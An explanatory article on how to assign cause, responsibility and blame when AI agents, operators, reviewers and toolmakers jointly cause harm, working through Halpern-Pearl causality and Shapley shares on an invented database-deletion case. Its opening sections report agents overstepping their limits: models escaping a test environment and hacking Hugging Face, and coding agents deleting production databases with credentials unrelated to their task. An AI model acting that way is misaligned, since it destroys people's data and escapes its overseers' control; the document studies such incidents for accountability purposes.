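# Assigning blame for incidents involving chains of people and AI agents

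## What it means to assign blame in a chain of people and AI agents

Assigning blame for an incident means working out who or what was responsible for a harmful outcome, and what should follow from that. Engineers do this after an outage and courts do it after an injury, using methods that developed separately. Both must now handle incidents involving AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions on computer systems with little human help. Harm in such an incident usually comes at the end of a chain. A person gives an instruction, an agent interprets it, and a tool carries out the agent's request, perhaps after another person has approved it. The companies that built and deployed the system are also involved. Such chains already cause real harm. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had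 escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### How work passes between people, agents and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a program, which engineers call the harness, runs it in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, divides the loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

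The harness sends the model one long text, which contains the instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues this text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness then runs the tool and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost. A tool can be a search engine, a database or a second agent, with its own model and tools, that does part of the job. Every tool acts with the permissions that somebody gave it, and it will execute a request even if the request is a mistake.

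A step is one decision by an agent or a person, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, from the instructions to the outcome. Each step becomes input for the steps after it, so mistakes can build on one another. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, describes agents that make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it.

The operator is the person who instructs or supervises the agent. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it into use. Many deployers set the harness to pause before risky actions until a human reviewer approves them.

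Even a short incident can involve many parties. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database (the live data that customers depend on) of PocketOS, a US company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on a model from Anthropic. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data. The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credentials error. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, it then found a connection to Railway that was unrelated to its task and deleted a storage volume to fix the error. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the latest backups were on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

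The same agent might have acted differently on another run. At each point in a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose an agent has written "the old files are in the", and the model gives "test" a probability of 60% and "production" 40%. Two runs with the same instructions and files can diverge at that word, and every later command depends on which word was picked. Operators can reduce the randomness, but small differences in how servers process requests can still make two runs diverge. The trajectory of an incident therefore records only one possible outcome and doesn't show how often the agent would have acted differently.

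### Four questions in one

People who ask who is to blame for an incident may want to know what caused the outcome, how much each party contributed, who acted culpably, or who must pay. The answers can differ, and some public arguments about AI incidents are never resolved because the two sides are answering different questions.

A dispute about Amazon's cloud business is an example. Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that an outage the previous December had come about through Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the report described Kiro as deciding autonomously to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Amazon answered that the interruption was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A senior employee quoted in the original report, according to The Decoder,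 said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If the reported sequence is right, these accounts are compatible, because the outage required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and access permissions that allowed it to. Amazon's "not AI" reasonably answers the question of which party should have acted differently, but the agent would still be one of the causes.

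An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Most outcomes have many but-for causes, most of them innocent. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases about AI, and first trained them on the story of a pensioner who loses $100,000 in benefits to identity theft. If the man had died before he retired, nobody could have stolen his benefits, so staying alive was a but-for cause of the loss, but no reasonable person would blame him for it. He had also forged his parents' will to cheat his sister, which was culpable but had no connection with the theft. Publishing his Social Security number online met all three requirements for fault under the study's simplified version of American negligence law: it was careless, the thief used the number, and anyone could have foreseen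 the danger.

Even when several parties are known to have caused an incident, people given the same facts disagree widely about how much each contributed. In one scenario from Nguyen and colleagues, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system frees up space by deleting another business's data from the shared server. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI system because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and wanted no separate share for the company behind it. Another assigned the system 35%, reasoning that it could delete only what the company's settings allowed. Such percentages mean little without the rule used to reach them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that where many agents work together, a chain of responsibility may have no unique logical end, much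 as in a corporation or an aircraft's flight system.

Culpability means deserving blame for one's conduct, and it depends on what a party could control and what it knew. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two standards. Under a standard of intention, a party is culpable only if it had a free choice and actually knew the relevant facts. Negligence requires only that the party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. A reviewer who approves a deletion without reading which data it covers is not culpable under the standard of intention, because they did not know what would be deleted, but may well be negligent because they did not check.

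People also judge cause and blame differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate a user and an AI system that had hacked bank accounts, on scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, ratings of how far the outcome had depended on each of the two did not differ significantly, but the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the system. The system hacked bank accounts in both versions, but when the user had asked only for money and the system had chosen hacking as the means, its blame rating rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50.

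Liability means owing a legal remedy for harm, and it can bear almost no relation to culpability. Suppose an injury is worth $100,000, and the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. American states divide such a loss in different ways, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the defendants' combined share from any one of them, so the rich defendant may have to pay $99,000. Where contributory negligence applies, the victim's own 1% of the fault rules out any compensation.

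An AI agent can be a cause of an incident, and it makes sense to ask how much its step contributed, but whether it can deserve blame is disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires, and another that holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that owns its actions as commitments, and that random variation between outputs is not choice. Under American tort law, an AI system also cannot be held responsible, because it is not a legal person and so cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone.

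Many people blame the agent anyway. Before they learned of that rule, 36% of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues assigned some fault to the AI system itself. Agents also produce text that reads like an admission. Crane asked the agent at PocketOS to explain itself and received what he called a written confession, which listed the safety rules the agent had violated. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent mistook a production database for a test one, destroyed it and wrote that it was to blame. An agent generates such text by the same sampling process as the command that deleted the data. The text may point an investigator to a safeguard that failed, but it doesn't give a customer anyone to sue. Investigators can establish that an agent caused harm without a theory of its mind, just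 as they can establish that a worn cable caused a fire.

### What a verdict is for

Which of the four questions matters most depends on why someone is asking. The usual purposes are to repair the system, to treat people fairly and to deter carelessness. When AI agents are involved, a developer can also use verdicts about past failures to train them.

If the aim is repair, it is most useful to identify the change that would most easily prevent a repeat, whoever is guilty. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface, and one of its engineers said that the same thing could not happen again. That change protects customers whether they agree with Crane that Railway's failings were worse than Cursor's or with his critics that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Amazon likewise introduced mandatory peer review for production access while denying that AI was the cause. Finding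 such changes requires good records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists logs of what users and agents did and of changes in permissions, as well as organisational records, such as who could approve what and which safeguards existed on paper.

Fairness concerns the people involved, such as an employee who faces dismissal or a customer who has lost data. Whether it is fair to blame the employee depends more on what they knew and what else they could have done than on their place in the chain. Showing that their action was a cause is not enough, since anyone in the same position might have done the same.

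Deterrence works only on parties that can respond to it. A company that expects to pay for deletions has a reason to build an undo function. But a reviewer who is punished for missing a danger that the screen did not show learns mainly to avoid reviewing. Deterrence can also conflict with fairness. Making the richest company pay for the whole loss may be the quickest way to get safer products, even if that company contributed little to the loss.

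When a developer trains an agent by penalising it for its part in a failure, the verdict changes the agent's future behaviour. The penalty therefore has to target a decision that would make failures rarer if made differently, and what the agent deserves is irrelevant. Unlike a mistaken verdict about an employee, which wrongs one person, a mistaken training signal can alter the model behind many agents at once.

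### The deletion example

The deletion example is an invented case for comparing methods on the same facts. A company keeps customer records in a production store and test records in a test store, but over the years staff have left some test records in the production store too. An operator tells an agent to "clear out the old test data". The instruction is ambiguous because it doesn't name a store. The agent picks the production store and requests its deletion. The harness passes the request to a reviewer, who approves it without looking. The storage tool deletes the whole store at once and has no undo, so the customer records are lost. The chain also includes the developer that trained the model and the company that deployed the agent and connected it to this tool.

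Most of this could have gone differently. The rates below are measured across many tasks of the same kind, and a "wrong request" is a request to delete the production store.

| | Ambiguous instruction | Clear instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 20% | 80% |
| Agent picks the production store | 40% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Reviewer misses a wrong request | 90% | 40% |

An ambiguous instruction makes the agent more likely to pick the wrong store and leaves the reviewer with nothing definite to check the request against. The reviewers' miss rate averages 50% over all tasks. That average weights ambiguous and clear instructions by how common they are and doesn't account for how often each leads to a wrong request.

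The miss rates are invented but plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing manual approval with an automated check, reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that an approval button does not prove oversight, and recommends measuring how often reviewers detect problems and how well they intervene. It adds that a request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action only notifies the reviewer. In the deletion example, the reviewer receives the request in time to refuse it.

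Given the same ambiguous words, the same model picks the production store in 40% of runs and the test store in the other 60%, and nobody investigates the runs where it picks the test store. An investigator who has only the trajectory of the failed run can't tell whether the agent picks the production store 4%, 40% or 100% of the time.

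## Causes found by asking what would have happened otherwise

The simplest way to find a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. This is the but-for test, which is also standard in law. In the deletion example, the customer records would have survived if the agent had picked the test store, so the agent's choice was a but-for cause of the loss.

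Researchers usually apply the test to a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others and on chance. A first model of the deletion needs only three variables. A is 1 if the agent requests deletion of the production store and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the reviewer approves, and D is 1 if the company loses the customer records. The storage tool carries out every approved request, so D = A ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". The values of A and R depend on factors outside the model, called the context, such as the random draw that determined which word the agent produced. To find out what would have happened if the agent had not requested deletion, an investigator replaces the equation for A with A = 0, keeps the other equations and solves them again. D is then 0, which means the records survive.

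### Two cases that defeat the but-for test

Suppose the company has two agents working on the same clean-up, with no reviewer, and both send the command to delete the production store at the same moment. Either command is enough on its own, so D = A₁ ∨ A₂, where ∨ means "or". If the first agent had not sent its command, the second would still have deleted the records, and vice versa. Neither command passes the but-for test, so by that test the deletion has no cause, although the two agents plainly destroyed the data. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

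In a case of pre-emption, the first agent's command deletes the store, and the second agent's command arrives a moment later, when there is nothing left to delete. Most people would say that the first agent caused the loss and the second didn't. But without the first command, the second would have deleted the store, so the loss would have happened anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle and Billy's rock, also on target, arrives too late.

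### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases, and Halpern later simplified it. In the modified version, an investigator may change the suspected cause and may also freeze other variables at the values they actually had. The suspected cause, X = x, can be one event or several together. M stands for the model, u for the context and φ for the outcome, and the sign ⊨ means that the model and context on its left make the statement on its right true. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

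1. The suspected cause and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
2. There is another value x′ for the suspected cause, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had taken the value x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the first two conditions.

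If the investigator freezes nothing, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

With two simultaneous commands, changing A₁ alone fails the second condition, because A₂ is still 1 and the records are still lost. Changing both to 0 saves the records, and neither command qualifies as a cause on its own, so the actual cause is the pair. Halpern calls each command part of a cause.

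For pre-emption, the model has to include which command did the deleting. Let H₁ be 1 if the first command deletes the store and H₂ be 1 if the second does. Then H₁ = A₁, H₂ = A₂ ∧ ¬H₁ (the second command works only if the first hasn't), and D = H₁ ∨ H₂. In the actual incident, H₁ was 1 and H₂ was 0. If the investigator freezes H₂ at 0 and changes A₁ to 0, the records survive, so the first command is an actual cause. Changing A₂ to 0 makes no difference whatever the investigator freezes, so the second command isn't one. Without H₁ and H₂, the two cases would have the same equation. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record from the storage tool of which command it carried out.

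Looking for joint causes also works better in experiments. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulated a payment system in which software agents deal with stuck payments while messages between the systems can arrive late or disappear. The study added known faults to cases that an agent had handled correctly, so the true cause of each loss was certain. In 70 cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time never found the cause in these cases, because the other fault still produced the loss. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss found it every time. The agents followed fixed rules, so every replay was exact, which it would not be with language models.

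### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The Halpern–Pearl definition determines only whether a party's conduct was a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's conduct decisive. If the conduct was not a cause, the degree is 0.

In an election with 11 voters, if the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, one voter's switch matters only after five others have switched, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If two agents issue duplicate delete commands, each command becomes decisive once the other is withdrawn, so k is 1 and each agent has responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern used an earlier version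 of the Halpern–Pearl definition, but *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a formula for the modified version that produces the same numbers in these cases.

These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in the 6–5 election. Dividing a failure into shares that add up to 100% takes a different method.

In pre-emption, the second agent's responsibility is always 0, but the first agent's depends on a convention. Freezing H₂ at its actual value changes nothing that happened, so k is 0 and the first agent's responsibility is 1. But this calculation assumes a scenario in which the second agent sends a working command to an intact store and deletes nothing. Chockler and Halpern allow an investigator to rule out such an unreasonable scenario. The investigator then has to suppose that the second agent never sent its command,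 which is one change and makes the first agent's responsibility 1/2. The formula from Alechina and colleagues also gives 1/2, because it counts frozen variables as well as changed ones.

The order in which the measure ranks the parties is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as halving the degree of responsibility with every extra change.

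None of this takes account of what anyone knew. For that, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility that a party should have expected to bear given what it knew before it acted. The investigator lists the situations s that the party considered possible, works out its responsibility in each, and weights them by how probable the party thought they were:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

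In one of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks any of the ten rifles is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### The deletion example with fixed events

Suppose for now that every party would act the same way again unless the investigator changes its conduct in the model. Since D = A ∧ R, the agent's choice and the reviewer's approval are each but-for causes of the deletion, with responsibility 1. Adding a second reviewer would not reduce their responsibility. If the tool needed two approvals and got both, either reviewer could have prevented the deletion by refusing, so all three parties would have responsibility 1.

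The missing undo function is also a but-for cause, but a model can show this only if it includes a variable for that function. When Sharma measured how such an omission can distort a verdict, a method that could change only the agent's steps attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 cases where faulty messages had caused it, for a total of $114,383.40. Investigators of the deletion who looked only at the agent and the reviewer would likewise miss the deployer's decision to connect the agent to a tool without an undo function.

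The operator's instruction is harder to judge. The trajectory shows that the instruction was ambiguous and that the agent picked the production store, but not whether the agent would have picked it anyway. If a clear instruction would have changed the agent's choice, the ambiguous instruction is a but-for cause with responsibility 1. Otherwise, it is a cause only if a clear instruction would have led the reviewer to refuse. Finding out which is true requires rerunning the agent in the same situation with a clear instruction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states this requirement in its title. One run may not be enough, because the agent might act differently on the next.

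The reviewer's degree of blame depends on what we assume the reviewer knew. Approving a request does no harm if the request names the test store, but has responsibility 1 for the loss if the request names the production store. The degree of blame therefore equals the probability that the request was wrong, given what the reviewer knew. The agent sends a wrong request on 12% of tasks (40% of the fifth that are ambiguous, plus 5% of the rest). A reviewer who knew only this average would have a degree of blame of 0.12. One who had noticed that the instruction was ambiguous would have 0.4, and one who had read the request and seen the word "production" would have 1.

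The reviewer in the example didn't look, so the lowest figure reflects what they actually knew. But Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have known. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either standard but gives no basis for choosing between them.

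### The choice of reference conduct

A but-for verdict compares what a party did with something else it could have done, its reference conduct, and changing the reference conduct can reverse the verdict. The reviewer's approval was a but-for cause of the loss if the reference conduct is a refusal. But if it is what a typical reviewer would have done, the records would probably have been lost anyway, because reviewers miss 90% of wrong requests that follow an ambiguous instruction.

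The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't remove this problem, because its second condition is met if even one alternative would have prevented the outcome. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, has a similar problem. It uses a language model to generate several small corrections to a step, re-runs everything after the step with each correction, and scores the step 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. Trying more corrections can therefore raise a step's score from 0 to 1, even though the original run hasn't changed.

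Whether one party counts as a cause can depend on what another party could have done. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the first company's only options were 0 and 100.

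Halpern (2014) argues that norms should determine which alternatives an investigator compares with what actually happened. The investigator considers only alternatives that are at least as normal as the actual events, and takes the standard of normality from law, contracts or the conduct of a reasonable person. A seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash can count as a cause of the death if it failed to meet the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash. Halpern concedes that this gives investigators a lot of freedom, since they can make any causal claim false by choosing a convenient ranking of what is normal.

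Choosing what conduct to compare against is easier when a rule existed before the incident. If company policy required reviewers to check which store a request names, the obvious comparison is with a reviewer who checked. The choice is harder for the agent if nobody had said how it should interpret "the old test data". An investigator then has to pick a standard after the fact, and the verdict is incomplete without that standard.

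### What a party could have known

Another objection is that a party may have had no way of foreseeing the harm it caused, like a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) therefore also requires that the party believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. On this account, a party's first duty is to make the harm less likely. If it can also make its own action less likely to be the cause, it should do so.

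It is hard to say what an AI agent believed. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid this question by asking what an AI system ought to take into account. They compare a human who decides every case with arrangements in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human. The blameworthiness of such an arrangement is the amount by which it raises the probability of an error, or zero if it doesn't. Investigators can reduce this figure if the arrangement saves money or time.

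One way to assign blame for an individual error is to check whether the human alone would have made the same error and whether the AI system asked for help. A test of this method used 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak image model looking for pneumonia and a stronger one playing the part of the doctor.

| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI system ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors |
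|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The doctor | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 83 |
| No | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 73 |

Accuracy fell from 0.896 with the doctor alone to 0.831 with the shared arrangement, on a standard score where 1 is perfect. For the 83 errors in the middle row, asking for help would have changed nothing because the doctor would have made the same error, so the failure to ask was not a but-for cause. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI system responsible under their framework, because a responsible system should always consider that a human might do better.

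This is a reasonable standard for a system that decides when to ask, and it answers the objection by judging the system on what it should have considered. But it doesn't fit the deletion example well. The X-ray study assumes that a doctor who gets a case from the AI system judges it as well as a doctor working alone. The reviewer of the deletion approved a finished request without examining it, but might well have picked the right store if doing the clean-up alone. Strictly applied, the rules would then put the error in the bottom row and assign the reviewer no responsibility for it, even though the agent did ask.

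### Responsibility for a strategy

The methods so far judge what each party did on one occasion. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead judge strategies, meaning how likely an agent is to choose each of its actions in a given situation. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose strategies together guarantee the outcome and the rest of the group could not guarantee it without that agent. They measure the degree of responsibility by calculating how likely the outcome is when some agents keep to their strategies and all the others do their best to prevent it.

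In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. When they brake, the first car fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash. If only the second brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.6, and if only the first brakes, it is 0.2. If both brake, they crash only if neither can stop, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Suppose that neither car brakes. The crash probability would have been 0.12 even if both had braked, so nobody is responsible for that part, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The first car's failure to brake raises the probability by 0.48 if it is counted before the second car's and by 0.8 if it is counted after, for an average of 0.64. The second car's failure raises it by 0.08 if counted first and by 0.4 if counted second, for an average of 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it has better brakes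 and could have done more to prevent the crash.

The same calculation applies to the deletion example. After an ambiguous instruction, the agent picks the production store in 40% of runs and the reviewer approves 90% of those requests, so the company loses its records with probability 0.36. Either party alone could reduce this risk to zero, and each is assigned half of it, 0.18. These figures measure the risk that the two strategies create together, so each party can still have a responsibility of 1 once the deletion has happened.

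Mu and Najib also build this measure into a formal logic, so that engineers can state a requirement such as "this agent's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.1" and have software check it against a model of the system before deployment. They prove that the memory needed for this check grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The logic can also describe agents that weigh responsibility against reward, and the paper gives a method for finding strategies where no agent would gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

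For language-model agents, the main obstacle is that the strategies must be memoryless, meaning an agent's choice depends only on the current state. A language model's choice depends on the whole text so far, so engineers would have to treat every different history as a separate state, and the formal model would quickly become too large to check. They would also need to know the probabilities, which a single trajectory doesn't contain. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates a step's effect by letting the same language model choose again at that point and measuring how the outcomes shift.

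## Dividing one failure into shares

Degrees of responsibility measure how close each party came to deciding an outcome alone, but they don't divide responsibility for it among the parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example in which player 3 can bring about the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. Each player belongs to a successful pair, so all three have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 is indispensable and the other two can replace each other. The Shapley value reflects this difference by assigning 2/3 to player 3 and 1/6 to each of the others.

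The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation. It works equally well for losses, and Mu and Najib used the same averaging for their two cars in the snow.

### How to calculate the shares

Suppose every party starts by following its reference conduct, and the parties then switch, one at a time, to what they actually did. Each switch may raise the probability of the loss. The increase is that party's marginal contribution, and it can depend on who switched before. A party's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of switching.

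Let v(S) be the probability of the loss when the parties in group S behave as they did and everyone else follows reference conduct. With n parties, the share of party i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S switch before i does. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of software agents behave, defines v(S) in the same way, using a baseline policy as the reference conduct.

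In the deletion example, the parties are the operator (O), the agent (A) and the reviewer (R). The reference conduct is a clear instruction for the operator, a fresh choice by the same model for the agent, and a careful review that stops every wrong request for the reviewer. A careful review always saves the records, so v(S) is 0 for every group without R. The other values are:

- v(R) = 0.05, because after a clear instruction the agent picks the production store in 5% of runs, and the reviewer approves.
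- v(O, R) = 0.40, because the ambiguous instruction raises that rate to 40%.
- v(A, R) = v(O, A, R) = 1, because the agent has picked the production store and the reviewer has approved.

Three parties can switch in six orders:

| Order | Operator | Agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| O, R, A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, O, R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, R, O | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R, O, A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
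| R, A, O | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.058** | **0.358** | **0.583** |

The operator's share is small because the ambiguous wording raises the risk in only one of the six orders. In the other five, it adds no risk because either the reviewer is still careful or the agent has already picked the production store.

The operator's instruction can affect the records only through how the agent and the reviewer respond to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide this kind of indirect effect among the agents that pass it on. The method lets some agents react to the changed action while the others repeat what they actually did, and averages the results over the possible groups.

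### The axioms behind the formula

Many other formulas would also produce shares. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. *MACIE* lists four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole amount.
- **Symmetry:** parties that contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a party that never makes a difference gets nothing.
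- **Additivity:** if an incident causes two separate losses, a party's share of the combined loss is the sum of its shares of each.

Additivity is mathematically convenient but has no obvious connection with fairness. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) proved that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity are enough to determine the Shapley value without it. Strong monotonicity means that a party's share must not fall if its marginal contribution to every group stays the same or rises.

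Young's proof relies on a fact Shapley had noticed, which also makes the shares easier to understand. Any case can be broken into pieces, each belonging to one group and arising only when every member of that group behaves as it did. Each group's members split its piece equally. In the deletion example, a piece of 0.05 belongs to the reviewer alone, 0.35 to the operator and reviewer together, and 0.95 to the agent and reviewer together. These add up to 1.35, which is too much, because the ambiguous instruction and the agent's actual choice are two routes to the same wrong request. A piece of −0.35, belonging to all three parties, corrects the overlap. The operator therefore gets half of 0.35 minus a third of 0.35, which is 0.058 again.

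### Who counts as a party

An investigator must list the parties and choose their reference conduct before applying the axioms, and both choices can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

The three-party calculation leaves out the company that made the storage tool. Suppose its reference conduct is to provide an undo function that would have prevented the loss. The loss then requires both the reviewer's approval and the missing undo function, so the reviewer and the company get equal shares. Every other share falls too, although nobody did anything differently.

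Splitting a party has a similar effect. If the tool had needed approval from two reviewers and both had approved without looking, each would get 0.371, like the reviewer and the toolmaker. Together they would bear 0.742 of the loss, compared with 0.583 for a single reviewer. A company's total could likewise change if an investigator listed its departments as separate parties.

The choice of reference conduct matters at least as much. A typical reviewer misses most wrong requests that follow an ambiguous instruction. Compared with that reviewer, the one who approved the deletion did little worse than normal, and most of their share passes to the agent and the operator. If the agent is instead compared with one that always picks the test store, the operator's share disappears, because such an agent would have been safe with either instruction.

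| Parties and reference conduct | Operator | Agent | Reviewer | Toolmaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties, careful reviewer | 0.058 | 0.358 | 0.583 | – | 1 |
| Toolmaker added | 0.029 | 0.229 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 1 |
| Three parties, typical reviewer | 0.255 | 0.575 | 0.150 | – | 0.98 |
| Three parties, careful reviewer, agent that always picks the test store | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | 1 |

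The total in the third row is 0.98 because a 2% chance of loss remains even when everyone follows reference conduct. After a clear instruction and a fresh choice by the agent, there is still a 5% chance of a wrong request, and a typical reviewer would miss 40% of those (5% × 40% = 2%). This remaining risk is not assigned to anyone.

### Two simpler rules

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed to measure voting power, uses the same marginal contributions but gives every group of other parties equal weight, regardless of how many orders produce it. In the three-party case with a careful reviewer, each party can join four groups of the others, including the empty group, so each marginal contribution has a weight of 1/4. The operator gets 0.088, the agent 0.388 and the reviewer 0.613. These add up to about 1.09, more than the whole loss.

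An even simpler rule is to correct one party's action at a time, leave the others unchanged, and measure how far the risk falls. This is the but-for test expressed in probabilities. A clear instruction alone would have changed nothing, because the agent's choice is held fixed, so the operator gets 0. A fresh choice by the agent would have reduced the risk from 1 to 0.4, so the agent gets 0.6. A careful review would have removed the risk, so the reviewer gets 1. The total is 1.6 because the rule counts the same reduction in risk in full for each party that could have achieved it.

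When several parties duplicate each other's contribution, the same rule can assign too little. If two agents send the same delete command at the same moment, the rule gives each agent 0, while the Shapley value gives each half. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, conclude from similar legal cases that a party can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it.

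In teams of language-model agents, several agents often check or repeat the same work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested the effect of this duplication by giving each agent an identical clone. Removing one agent then made no difference, since its clone could still do the job. In one case, the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, but removing agents one at a time produced scores of 0, 8 and 0. An investigator who relied on the removal scores would have wrongly concluded that the first role contributed nothing.

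### When an agent improves and its blame rises

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares these rules for agents that act together over many steps. At each step, all the agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The group then receives a reward, and the state changes with known probabilities. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The amount to divide is the inefficiency, Δ, which is the expected total reward under the best joint policy minus the expected total under the policies the agents actually follow. Later rewards count for slightly less in both totals.

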